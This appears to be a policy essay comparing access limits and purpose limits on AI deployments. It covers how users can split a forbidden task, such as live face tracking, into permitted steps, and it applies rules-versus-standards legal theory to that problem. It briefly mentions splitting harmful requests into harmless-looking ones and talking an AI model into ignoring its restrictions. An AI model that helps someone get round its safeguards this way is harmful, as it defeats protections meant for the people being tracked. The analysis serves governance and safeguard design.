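# Limiting AI by How It Is Accessed or by What It Is Used For, When Tasks Can Be Split

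## Two ways to limit what an AI system is used for

Companies and governments that let people use an artificial intelligence (AI) system rarely let them use it for everything. Some limits restrict how a person accesses the system. For example, a police force may run face matching on recorded video but not on a live camera. Other limits restrict what the system is used for, so a customer may run it however they like, except for mass surveillance. Both kinds appear in statutes, AI companies' terms of use and contracts with government agencies, sometimes in the same sentence. They have different strengths, and the difference matters most when a user can split a forbidden task into smaller steps.

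### Access limits and purpose limits

The *deployment interface* is the technical and organisational arrangement through which a user reaches an AI capability. It includes the type of input the system accepts (typed text, stored video, a live feed), its speed, how much it does without a person's approval, and where it runs. The same face-matching model can have different deployment interfaces, such as a web page where a clerk uploads one photograph at a time, or a street camera system that compares every passer-by with a watch list.

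An *access limit* restricts the deployment interface, whatever the user wants to achieve. Three examples:

- The system accepts recordings but no live video.
- An AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions such as sending messages or moving money, must wait for a human click before each action.
- The model runs on the provider's cloud servers and never on a computer aboard a vehicle or drone, a type of limit that figures in OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the US Department of War.

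A *purpose limit* restricts the end for which someone uses a capability, however they reach it. Three more examples, all from the policies of two large American developers:

- No mass domestic surveillance, which OpenAI lists in its principles for national security partnerships among the government uses it will not support.
- No political campaigning, a ban in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which cover its customers generally.
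- No scoring of people for trustworthiness or social behaviour without their knowledge or consent, a ban in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*.

An access limit applies in the same way whatever the user's goal is, as long as the interface stays the same. A purpose limit depends on the goal instead, so changing only the interface doesn't affect it.

The idea of governing AI through its interface goes back to the first commercial language models. Shevlane (2022) named and theorized this approach in *Structured Access*. A developer keeps the model on its own servers and offers users a controlled interaction with it instead of handing out the software. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI opened to approved customers in 2020. OpenAI sorted applications into those it considered generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), those it disallowed (spam) and those it judged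 case by case (writing social media posts). A provider that hosts its own model can also cap the number of requests each customer makes. Shevlane called all such measures "use controls", which cover "who, what, when, where, why, how". Of these, "why" concerns purpose limits, while "when", "where" and "how" mostly concern access limits.

### Limits on ability and limits on users

The other two limits concern what the model can do and who can use it. A *capability limit* removes an ability from the model, so nobody can use that ability through any interface. A limit on users keeps the ability but restricts who may use it. Shevlane illustrates both with a developer who wants to prevent a language model from being used for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, or could vet customers and turn away those who want to diagnose patients.

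Limits on a model's capabilities affect legitimate users as well as malicious ones. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses making a deployed model "unlearn" abilities that have both good and bad uses, but warns that this could make the model useless to legitimate researchers. One alternative it describes is to keep the ability in the model and check a user's permission only when the user tries to use it. Anthropic does something similar by letting security professionals and life scientists apply for versions of its products with adjusted safeguards. Its policy also limits who can use its products by forbidding customers to pass access on to people outside the regions it supports.

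The table sets the four kinds side by side for two worries.

| Kind of limit | Against medical diagnosis by AI | Against tracking people through a city |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Train the model without medical text | Train the model so that it cannot match faces |
| User | Admit only licensed doctors | Admit only vetted agencies |
| Access | Accept typed questions but no scans | Accept no live camera feeds |
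| Purpose | Forbid diagnosis | Forbid tracking |

Lawmakers outside the United States and China mostly limit conduct. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found that prohibitions address what somebody does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. They argue that this delays enforcement until harm has occurred.

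A related and better-known policy debate is about whether law should regulate AI models, their uses or the companies that build them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating the companies, at least for the most advanced systems. They mainly address what should make someone subject to regulation. The choice between limiting access and limiting purpose comes later, when someone has decided to restrict a deployed system and has to write the restriction.

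### One worry, two wordings

Suppose a city's residents fear that someone will use AI to follow them from street to street. A rule to prevent this could limit purpose ("no tracking people through a city") or access ("no live camera feeds").

Anthropic has taken the first course. Its policy bars users from tracking people without their consent by monitoring their location, biometrics (bodily features such as the face) or movements, whether in real time or "through analysis of previously collected data". OpenAI's policy comes closer to the second course in banning "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces". That ban doesn't cover a customer who runs the same face matching on yesterday's footage. Broader lines in the policy, such as the one against monitoring or profiling people's private information without authorisation, may still apply, so OpenAI in effect uses both wordings.

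The EU AI Act, the most prominent law in this field, also mixes them. This European Union regulation has been in force since 1 August 2024 and binds those who provide, deploy, import or distribute AI systems on the EU market, with obligations that take effect in stages (law firm Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). Article 5 has prohibited a short list of practices since 2 February 2025. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 added to that list and postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

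Several of the bans in Article 5 are purpose limits. Nobody may use AI to infer the emotions of workers or students, except for medical or safety reasons, whether the system watches them live or reads a file. But the Article also bans "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, with exceptions for aims such as finding a missing person. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that a real-time system captures, compares and identifies live, while a "post" system does so afterwards, using stored material such as CCTV recordings. Recital 32 of the Act gives the legislators' reasons for drawing the line at immediacy, which are the feeling of constant surveillance, the immediate impact and the limited chance to check or correct a mistake.

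That ban limits both access ("real-time") and purpose ("for law enforcement"). It doesn't cover a shop that scans faces live or police officers who search an archive, although other rules may apply to each. OpenAI's rule on automation also combines the two kinds of limit, forbidding the automation of high-stakes actions without human review (access) in areas such as housing, credit and migration (purpose). Such combinations are common enough that calling a whole clause an "access limit" can mislead. It is safer to consider each limit separately and identify which one a user would have to get round.

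### Who sets the limits, and what they can see

A legislature can set the heaviest penalties but usually sees the least of daily use, and it learns what the law requires others to report. Article 5 of the EU AI Act requires police to get authorisation from a court or an independent authority before each use of live identification, except in urgent cases. It also requires notice to two regulators, who send annual reports to the European Commission. For most other banned practices, the Article requires no such reporting, and regulators depend on complaints and investigations. The compliance guide *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)* gives the maximum fine for a violation as 35 million euros or 7% of turnover.

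AI companies set limits through their usage terms, which vary a good deal. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compared five companies and found a ban on surveillance and law-enforcement purposes in the terms of Anthropic and OpenAI, but not in those of DeepSeek, Google or xAI. Usage terms can also apply public law to individual customers. For example, OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements* repeats the Act's ban on live identification almost word for word.

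A company that runs the model on its own servers sees far more than a legislature does, including every request, the customer's account, the volume of use and often the region. It does not keep all of this for long. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed major providers' documentation as of May 2026 and found that OpenAI kept abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, with options for customers to exclude their content or have nothing retained. Google's standard period was 90 days. A company can cut users off but cannot fine them. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to warn users or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access.

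The company loses most of that power when it publishes the model for download. Licences for downloadable models still contain purpose limits. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) lists military use among DeepSeek's restrictions, and says that misusing Meta's Llama 4 is penalised by termination of the licence. But the model is then on the user's own computer, and Shevlane points out that the developer has no direct way to monitor or police what happens there. Access limits are even weaker, because the user now builds the interface.

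Contracts between a seller and a particular buyer are the third source of limits, and they can loosen the general terms as well as tighten them. Anthropic allows itself to tailor its restrictions to the mission and legal authority of certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. What the seller can observe then depends on what the buyer agrees to show. OpenAI mentions audit logs and software that flags misuse in its national security principles, but it also accepts that in highly sensitive settings its visibility "may appropriately be limited". If there is sustained conflict with those principles, OpenAI's stated remedy is to narrow, suspend or end the partnership, which is a much stronger threat to a customer who depends on the product than to one who has another supplier ready.

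### What each kind offers

Software can check most access limits without any information about the user's intentions. It can count requests per minute, refuse a video stream, or hold an action until somebody clicks to approve it. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway, a checkpoint between a company's staff and outside AI models, with automated policies on who may use which model, how much they may spend and how fast. The three companies Ansari examined most closely (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) all have products with rate limits, restrictions on where a model runs and permission gates for agents' actions, and two of them have a way to shut down a running deployment. According to Ansari, these controls hold when the operator cooperates and the user has low to medium capability, but no mechanism in the survey rated adequate against a highly capable state that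 runs the system itself.

In legal terms, access limits tend to be rules, which fix in advance what is allowed, as a speed limit does. Purpose limits are closer to standards, because someone has to decide what they allow when judging a case.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) gives arguments for and against technical criteria. Regulators like such criteria because they are easy to define, measure and verify, and because a technical barrier can prevent an act that a prohibition would only make illegal. But a technical feature is only a proxy for the harm, so a rule based on it misses people who reach the same outcome by other means and catches people who do no harm. Wang and colleagues are discussing the size and computing power of models, but the objection also applies to interfaces. For example, a ban on live camera feeds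 would shut down a drowning detector at a swimming pool but would not stop a stalker from searching an archive.

A purpose limit avoids that mismatch because it is defined by the harm. Anthropic's ban on tracking needs no new wording when a new kind of sensor comes on the market. But someone has to find out what the user intends, and the request alone may not reveal it. For example, a wedding photographer and a stalker can both ask a system to find one face in a folder of pictures.

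Computer scientists have tried to make purpose something a machine can check. Some databases attach permitted purposes to each piece of data and compare them with the purpose a user declares. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) adapts this idea to agents by turning the user's current request into a short-lived certificate that limits which tools the agent may use for that request. The certificate supports a decision about one action, but the paper acknowledges that it does not prove that every later use of the data will respect a privacy purpose.

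Users can weaken both kinds of limit by *splitting*, which means dividing a forbidden task into steps that are each permitted and then joining the results. For example, someone who may not connect a live camera can save the footage in one-minute files, submit each file as a recording, and combine the matches to trace a person's path across the city. No step breaks the access limit, but the user still tracks the person, with a delay of about a minute. The same user would break a purpose limit on tracking from the start, because the goal never changes. But they can request the face matching and the map separately, with a harmless explanation for each, and whoever enforces the limit may see only one request. If users can split tasks like this, does an access limit do more than delay and inconvenience them, and does a purpose limit work any better?

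## The argument that splitting defeats access limits

A user who cuts a live feed into one-minute files obeys a ban on live video and can still follow someone across a city. The general argument behind this example has three premises:

1. The user can reach the forbidden result through steps that are each permitted.
2. Splitting the task costs the user less than the result is worth to them.
3. Nobody who is able to intervene connects the steps in time.

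If all three are true, the access limit does not prevent the result.

A ban on live video forbids only a way of accessing the system, but it is meant to prevent some result, such as the tracking of people through a city. "The forbidden result" here means the result that a ban is meant to prevent.

The premise about permitted steps requires only that the split version be possible and good enough for the user's purpose, even if it is worse than the original. Research on AI models confirms that users can sometimes get harmful results by dividing a task into requests that each look harmless. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes this as a weakness of current safeguards.

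Whether splitting is worth the effort depends on the user. Someone obsessed with finding a former partner may spend every evening cutting up video, while a shop that is mildly curious about its customers will not. The argument therefore has to be made separately for each kind of user, because the same limit can stop the shop without stopping the stalker.

The premise that nobody connects the steps fails only if someone recognizes the pattern, has the power to stop it, and acts in time. A friend who sees the finished map on the stalker's laptop may recognize the pattern but cannot cut off the service. An employee of the video service who notices the pattern a month later can close the account, but by then the stalker has the address. AI agents may make this premise true more often. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that agents plan and adapt over long sequences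 of actions, and that responsibility for them is fragmented among the companies that develop and deploy them, which it calls the "many hands problem". A company that supplies one component may never learn what the whole sequence was for.

The first premise does not hold for a limit on using AI for tracking, because the user's goal makes every step a breach. The user has to rely on nobody noticing.

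### Lying, tricking and switching

People often confuse splitting with other ways of getting around a limit. For example, a video service might accept recordings but not live feeds, and ask customers to state why they want a face identified.

A customer who wants to stalk someone but enters "missing relative" as their purpose is lying. One who finds an input that makes the software accept a live feed, or who talks an AI model into ignoring its restrictions, is tricking the system, and the safeguard has failed. A customer can also switch to a competitor that accepts live feeds, or download a model and run it at home. The original service's limit still works, but it no longer affects that customer.

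A customer who splits the task does not need to do any of this. They send real recordings to a service that is working as designed, and everything they tell it may be true.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A company can check what customers say about themselves and train its model to resist manipulation, and a legislature can bind all competitors at once. But none of these measures stops a truthful customer from sending one genuine recording after another. In practice people mix the methods, for example by giving a false reason for each permitted step, so fixing one weakness leaves the others in place.

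### What a user can divide

The simplest way to split a task is over time, with one person using one service for every step but leaving gaps between steps. The gaps may last seconds, as with video clips, or months. Because providers delete their logs after a time, requests made six months apart may never appear in the same log.

A user can also divide a task among people. Five friends might each submit the footage from one neighbourhood, or an employer might give each contractor a single piece of work. The contractors may not know what they are contributing to, so each would give an honest and harmless answer if questioned. But people talk about their work, and anyone who works out the plan can report it.

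A user who splits the task across tools matches faces in one program, plots the locations in another and writes up the result by hand. Some of these steps, such as plotting locations, can be done on paper without AI, so a limit on an AI system does not prevent them.

Finally, a user can split a task across suppliers, each providing a part that its own rules allow. This differs from switching to a competitor because no single supplier does the whole job.

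Journalists did this with satellite images in 2026, for a purpose few readers would object to. Planet Labs, an American company whose satellites can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day, held back new images of the Middle East during the US-Israeli war with Iran. On 4 April it made the hold indefinite at the US government's request. Some journalists simply switched to other sellers, such as the European company Airbus. But a *Washington Post* team that wanted to count the damage to US bases had to combine several sources. According to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), the team compared images published by Iran with older Planet images and with coarser ones from Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, reports that the team located 128 Iranian images,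 checked 109 of them against the European ones, and documented damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 sites. The evidence was good enough to publish, though Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that up-to-date Planet images would have allowed more precision and full confidence that the Iranian pictures were real.

### Essential features

The premise about permitted steps is false when the limit removes an *essential feature*. An essential feature is a property of access, such as immediacy, without which no sequence of permitted steps can achieve a given purpose.

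The words "any sequence" make this a demanding test. A single workaround, even one nobody has thought of yet, would disprove the claim that a feature is essential. So anyone making the claim needs a reason why no workaround can exist, not just a failure to think of one.

For some features, no such reason is available. If a service limits each answer to one page, a patient user can still get ten pages by making ten requests. Splitting a task cannot remove a delay in the same way. If one unavoidable step takes a day, the whole sequence takes at least a day, however the user arranges the other steps. Immediacy is therefore the best candidate for an essential feature.

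Physical materials can play the same role. Wang and colleagues point out that someone with an idea for a biological weapon still needs hazardous materials and specialised laboratory equipment. A series of text requests can't supply these. But Wang and colleagues also warn that AI might find ways to use materials that are easier to obtain, so a feature that is essential today may not stay essential.

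Whether a feature is essential also depends on the purpose. Immediacy, for example, is essential to some uses of facial recognition but not others. The useful comparison for each use is between how long the permitted steps take and how long the result remains useful.

### Thirty-second clips

Imagine that the video service refuses live feeds but accepts any finished recording. A user points a camera at a railway station, saves the video in 30-second clips and sends each one as soon as it is complete. Uploading a clip takes 5 seconds and processing it takes another 10, so the service finishes each clip before the next one is ready and no queue builds up.

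How soon the user learns that a wanted person has appeared depends on when the face enters the clip. If it appears *t* seconds after the start, then

delay = (30 − *t*) + 5 + 10 seconds.

A face that appears at the start of the recording is identified 45 seconds later, because the other 30 seconds have to be recorded first. A face at the end is identified after 15 seconds. If people appear at random moments, the average delay is 30 seconds.

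If someone waits four minutes on a platform, even the slowest case leaves the user three minutes and 15 seconds to send a guard over. The service has never accepted a live feed, yet the user has done what most people would want one for. The EU's ban on live facial recognition by police raises the same problem of deciding how short a delay must be to count as live.

If the camera were at a ticket gate that a person passes in three seconds, the quickest possible identification would come 12 seconds after the person had gone through. Shorter clips would help only a little, because the delay can't fall below 15 seconds whatever the clip length. With 5-second clips, the delay would be between 15 and 20 seconds, assuming that each upload and each analysis took as long as before, and the service would have to work on several clips at once.

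The user can avoid the need for immediate recognition at the gate by moving the camera. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 63 metres in 45 seconds, so if everyone reaches the gate through one long corridor, a camera 65 metres back gives the user a name about a second before the person arrives. Another 30 metres would give a guard time to react. Immediacy is therefore essential to recognising someone *with a camera at the gate*, but not to keeping that person out of the station. Anyone who tests a limit against a purpose has to describe the purpose as the user would, and the user probably doesn't care where the camera is.

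The 15-second delay also depends on the equipment. A faster connection and processor could bring it under three seconds, and the split would then work at the gate too, with no change to the rule. A provider that wants to rule out quick results has to set a minimum delay.

### A delay of one day

Suppose the service now releases no result until 24 hours after recording. The user could put a false date on the footage, but that would be lying, not splitting, and the provider can prevent it by holding every file for 24 hours after upload. Within the service, no arrangement of clips or accounts makes the result arrive sooner.

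| What the user wants to do | How soon the result is needed | With 30-second clips | With a 24-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop someone at a gate, using a camera there | Within 3 seconds | Too late | Too late |
| Stop someone waiting on a platform | Within 4 minutes | In time | Too late |
| Follow someone from camera to camera | Within a few minutes | In time | Too late |
| Find out who attended a demonstration | Within days or weeks | In time | In time |
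| Learn someone's daily routine | Within weeks | In time | In time |

The delay prevents every use that depends on knowing where a person is now, but almost none that depend on knowing where the person has been. A government that wants the names of demonstrators can wait until the next day, and so can an employer who wants to know which employees met a union organiser.

Daily routines are the hardest case for the 24-hour delay, because old footage of them can show where someone will be. If three weeks of footage show that someone stands on the same platform at 8:10 every weekday, a stalker can be there at 8:10 the next weekday. The delay therefore protects commuters much less than people whose movements are irregular.

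A minimum delay also blocks some good uses. Parents looking for a child lost in the station need the answer within minutes, just as a kidnapper does, so the delay blocks both.

Satellite images give a real example of such delays, although the restriction there is on pictures and not on an AI system. In July 2026 the EU agreed to a US request to hold back some Copernicus data by 24 hours, as Al Arabiya's *EU grants US request to delay satellite images' release* (2026) reported. The decision covered two kinds of satellite and a part of the sea near the Strait of Hormuz, which the United States and Iran were fighting to control. Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* describes the effect: an image that might have helped someone track events becomes a record of yesterday. A ship travelling at 15 knots can be 360 nautical miles away by the time its picture comes out. A building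 will be exactly where it was. (In November the EU restricted its Middle East images again, according to Noovo Info's *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026).)

Planet's hold began on 6 March as a four-day delay, grew to 14 days within a week, and became indefinite in April, so the effects of different lengths on different users can be compared. The company said it wanted to stop adversaries from using the images to target allied forces and civilians. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that "a two-week delay solves the targeting problem" and doubted that an indefinite hold added anything. If Lair is right, attackers needed recent images, and a two-week delay made the images too old for targeting. This is more convincing for ships and troops, which move, than for hangars, though an old picture of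 a hangar won't show whether last night's strike hit it.

The same delays seriously hampered journalists. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, said that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while the facts are still in dispute. Even the original four-day delay was longer than that. The *Post* team was still able to count the damage months later. Nobody can say how many attacks the delays prevented, if any. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from American companies, and Iran had other sources, including Chinese ones.

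### Limits that users can beat

If all three premises are true, it follows only that the limit won't keep the result from a user who is willing to split the task. The limit may still change how often people reach the result, how long they take and what they reveal along the way.

Volume is the easiest of these to calculate. One camera running all day produces 2,880 clips of 30 seconds. If the service accepts 500 clips a day from each account, one account covers a single camera for four hours and ten minutes, enough to watch a platform through the morning and evening rush. Watching 100 cameras around the clock would take 288,000 clips a day, which requires 576 accounts. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about technical and physical barriers in general, which can make an activity "prohibitively difficult or expensive to carry out at scale" without making it impossible. Software can automate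 the uploads, but somebody still has to open and pay for the accounts, and how much that discourages people depends on what the result is worth to them.

A less obvious benefit of slowing users down is that it gives the provider time to connect the steps and refuse to release the results. With 30-second clips, the provider has at most 45 seconds to notice what is going on before the user gets a result, whereas a 24-hour hold gives it a day. Many purposes, such as identifying demonstrators, are still achievable after the delay. But a limit that doesn't make the forbidden result impossible can still help make the third premise false, provided that someone examines the uploads.

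Splitting can also reveal bad faith. Under a ban on live video, someone who wants a live feed has to upload video in an unusual pattern, such as a clip every 30 seconds, each starting where the last one ended and sent moments after recording. A person searching an old archive rarely needs the last half-minute right away, so the pattern is evidence against a user who later claims to have misunderstood the rule. It isn't proof, since many security cameras automatically save video in short files, and an honest shopkeeper may have set the system to upload them. Without the ban, however, a stalker and a shopkeeper would both connect their cameras directly, and the provider would have even less evidence to tell them apart.

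How much these limits help depends on the harm. Mass surveillance requires volume, so a cap that forces the user to run 576 accounts makes it harder. A stalker is looking for one person and may need only one camera, so the cap of 500 clips a day would not hinder them. The 24-hour delay would not hinder them much either if the victim takes the same train every morning.

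## What the theory of rules and standards predicts

Under a ban on live video, a user who sends 30-second clips can still learn within 45 seconds that a wanted person has appeared. A lawmaker could respond with a sharper rule, such as a minimum delay of 24 hours, or with a standard, such as a ban on "unreasonably fast" face matching that lets a judge decide in each case what that means. Legal scholars have long compared rules and standards, but mostly for people who either obey the law or break it. A user who splits a task does neither, so the comparison needs some changes to fit this case.

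### Counting the costs

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. In this analysis, they differ only in when the law's content is decided. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, illustrates the difference with water pollution. A rule might list prohibited substances, while a standard might forbid releasing "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

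The argument has four steps:

1. Rules cost more to write. Someone has to study the substances before listing them, while a standard postpones that work.
2. Standards cost more to apply. With a list, a factory manager or a judge looks the substance up. Without one, both have to investigate it, and the manager also has to guess what the judge will conclude.
3. People follow rules more closely, because they can find out more cheaply what the law requires. Fewer of them give up harmless activities out of caution, and fewer do harm in the mistaken belief that the law allows it.
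4. The lawmaker pays for writing a rule once, but the savings come every time someone consults or applies it. Rules therefore tend to suit frequent conduct, and standards suit conduct so varied that any particular situation is rare.

Kaplow's example of frequent conduct is the disposal of dry-cleaning fluid. Thousands of small shops face the same question and few could answer it alone, so it makes sense for a regulator to answer it once. For a chemical that hardly anyone uses, studying how to dispose of it might cost more than it saves. A good rule may produce almost no lawsuits because nearly everyone obeys it, so frequency is measured by how often people do the thing, not how often they go to court over it.

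Whether a rule or a standard costs less overall depends on how often it has to be applied, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a regulator wants to limit how quickly customers can get results from a face-matching service. Writing a rule with an exact minimum delay costs $200,000, mostly for research, while writing a standard against "unreasonably fast" matching costs $20,000. Each time a customer sets up a system and has to work out whether it is legal, legal advice and enforcement cost an average of $100 under the rule and $1,000 under the standard.

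| Number of cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $205,000 | $70,000 |
| 200 | $220,000 | $220,000 |
| 1,000 | $300,000 | $1,020,000 |

The rule and the standard cost the same at 200 cases. If customers also sometimes misjudge the standard, and their mistakes do $100 of harm per case on average, the rule becomes cheaper from 180 cases on. If we ignore mistakes but suppose the provider used software to judge each system, cutting the cost per case from $1,000 to $190, the standard would stay cheaper up to 2,000 cases.

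### Where the numbers come from

Eric Posner, in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* (1997), argues that a real legislature usually can't get the numbers it needs to use Kaplow's model. It would have to estimate the cost of writing the rule, the cost of enforcing the standard, the price of legal advice, and the probability of harm both when people know the law and when they don't. It would also have to guess how many people will look up the law, since some will check a rule but not pay a lawyer to interpret a standard.

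A study thorough enough to give the legislature all the numbers would also show what the law ought to say, so the legislature might as well write the rule. A narrower study, covering only the choice between a rule and a standard, would cost money too, so the legislature would first have to decide whether it was worth commissioning. That decision may need its own study, and so on without end. Lawmakers could rely on general knowledge instead, but it is unclear why they would know enough to choose the form of a law and too little to choose its content.

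Posner doesn't think this defeats economic analysis, because models can identify factors that matter even when nobody can measure them precisely. But Posner also finds that the model describes lawmakers' behavior poorly. Legislatures mostly copy earlier laws, and courts state a rule when past cases are consistent and a standard when they aren't.

The objection is a good reason not to treat the table above as a method for drafting laws. It weakens the claim about direction less, because a regulator who knows none of the figures can still see that a tenfold increase in similar cases strengthens the argument for a rule. But splitting tasks makes the measurement problem worse in one respect, because there is no record of how many people would use a way around a limit until someone has published it.

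Standards also have a weakness that Kaplow's model leaves out. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) considers firms that know better than the regulator how much it would cost them to comply. Under a standard, firms act first, and the regulator learns about their costs from what they do, which can lead to requirements that fit better. But a firm that is large relative to its market can choose its actions to influence what the standard ends up requiring. If one company supplied most face matching, for example, it might build all its products around a ten-second delay and then claim that a longer one would be ruinous. Firms can't influence a rule this way, because its content is settled before they act, though they can still look for a way round it.

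### When the words and the purpose come apart

A rule is *over-inclusive* when it forbids things that don't cause the harm it was meant to prevent, and *under-inclusive* when it allows things that do. Adding detail to a rule can reduce both errors, though no list of details covers everything. Kaplow points out that rules are not always cruder than standards, since tax codes draw far finer distinctions than a jury would if asked what a person ought to pay.

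In *Formalism*, Schauer (1988) asks what an official should do when a rule gives the wrong answer. He uses the familiar example of a town that bans vehicles from its park to keep it quiet. Someone wants to put up a statue of a truck there. If the statue counts as a vehicle, as Schauer assumes for the sake of argument, the wording of the rule forbids it, even though the reason for the rule doesn't apply because a statue makes no noise.

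Letting the statue in would follow the reason for the ban, but Schauer argues that an official who always follows the reason no longer has a rule. If the ban applies only when it serves its purpose, the official could consult the purpose directly and ignore the ban. A ban is a rule only if it counts as a reason for a decision even where it serves its purpose badly. An official who follows the purpose instead still faces the same difficulty, because that purpose serves a further purpose, and the two can conflict. Suppose the town wants a quiet park so that its residents can enjoy themselves, and they would all enjoy a motorcade for a local Olympic champion. Keeping the motorcade out would preserve the quiet but deprive the residents of something they would enjoy.

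According to Schauer, the main advantage of rules is that people can predict how officials will apply them. An official who is allowed to exempt the statue must have the power to decide what the ban is for, and someone else with that power may decide differently about the next object. Schauer concedes that rules can block the best decision, and does not claim that they are fairer or wiser than case-by-case judgement.

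Splitting creates the opposite problem from the statue case, where the words of the park rule covered something that its purpose didn't. The words of a ban on live video don't cover 30-second clips, although its purpose does. Schauer's point about power applies here too. If an official extends the ban to clips because they allow the same surveillance, that stops the person watching the station, but a shopkeeper whose security camera happens to save short files can no longer rely on the text. Even if the official is right about both of them, the law may become harder for everyone else to predict.

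The predictability that Schauer describes helps people who want to get round rules. The socio-legal scholars Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan studied how companies kept to the letter of tax and accounting rules while defeating their purpose, which they called "creative compliance". When a rule has a precise definition, a company's advisers can design a transaction that falls just outside it. McBarnet and Whelan did not expect broad principles to solve this problem for good, because companies press for guidance on what a principle means, and that guidance can become new rules for advisers to work around.

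People disagree about whether this deserves blame. Cornut St-Pierre (2019), in *Investigating Legal Consciousness through the Technical Work of Elite Lawyers*, describes one camp that sees tax avoidance as ordinary planning and another that groups it with fraudulent evasion because both have the same aim and effect. People could react to the user with the clips in the same two ways.

Kaplow's 1997 article makes an exception for this problem. When a law has to restrain fraud, especially tax evasion, spelling out its content in advance may help people evade it. Some uncertainty can then be useful, because nobody can be sure that a scheme will work. This reverses one of the main arguments for rules, which is that people comply more when they can predict the law, as when dry cleaners dispose of their fluid properly. Lawmakers can try to encourage compliance and still deter evasion by adding an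 anti-abuse rule, which is a standard, to detailed rules. David Weisbach has defended this approach for tax law.

### Vague access limits and precise purpose limits

An access limit can be a rule or a standard, and so can a purpose limit, because what a limit restricts is a separate choice from when someone settles its content. Access limits are often exact and purpose limits are often vague, which makes it easy to equate access limits with rules and purpose limits with standards.

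| | Rule (content fixed in advance) | Standard (content settled when someone judges the case) |
|---|---|---|
| **Access limit** | No face match within 24 hours of upload | No face match "without significant delay" |
| **Purpose limit** | No use in deciding home-loan applications | No use that unreasonably invades privacy |

The vague access limit in the table is worded much like the EU AI Act's definition of real-time identification. It can stop some splitting that a literal ban on live feeds can't. For the 30-second clips, a judge could decide that 45 seconds is not a significant delay and rule against the user. But the limit doesn't protect people at a demonstration whom a government identifies a day later, because a day is clearly a significant delay. Writing an access limit as a standard lets a judge adjust how much access it allows, but it still doesn't limit what the AI is used for.

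The precise purpose limit has a different weakness, which is that it can be hard to tell when someone has broken it. The meaning of "no use in deciding home-loan applications" is clear. But suppose a bank employee asks an AI system to summarise an applicant's spending, later asks it how stable jobs in the applicant's trade are, and uses both answers to refuse the loan. The employee has broken the law, but an official who sees either request alone can't tell. A precise rule removes doubt about what the law requires but not about what somebody did, which is often the bigger problem with purpose limits.

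The wording of a limit doesn't reliably show whether it is a rule or a standard. For Kaplow, the difference depends on how much people can know in advance. If a regulator announces that it will treat any delay of an hour or more as significant, a limit that uses the words "without significant delay" becomes a rule in practice, even though its wording is as vague as before. This helps honest customers, who no longer need a lawyer, but it also helps someone who wants results as fast as possible, because they now know that a 60-minute delay is enough to avoid the limit.

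Purpose limits can also turn rigid, for the reason Schauer's motorcade illustrates. A purpose is flexible only until someone puts it into specific words. Once a company writes "no tracking people without their consent" into its terms, that wording may not match the reasons behind it. Parents searching a station's cameras for a lost teenager who doesn't want to be found are tracking someone without consent. A company that refuses them is applying a purpose limit as rigidly as the town that keeps out the statue.

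### Beginning with principles

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply this debate to the companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. They contrast principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a duty to test models for dangerous capabilities using a set protocol. Their principles are close to standards, since someone has to work out later what they require. Specific rules give companies more certainty than principles do and are easier to enforce, but they are less adaptable, can go out of date quickly and can encourage box-ticking.

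Schuett and colleagues treat the choice as a matter of degree. For nine safety practices, including security controls and monitoring for misuse, they ask how specific each requirement should be and who should specify it. They recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside parties closely monitor how companies apply them, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. They think the requirements should probably become more like rules over time, though some could be rules from the start.

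This advice rests on seven assumptions, and the paper accepts that a more rule-based approach might be better if they are wrong:

- People understand the risks poorly, and the risks are changing fast.
- Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
- Developers are in the best position to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
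- Regulators are better at judging what companies do than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

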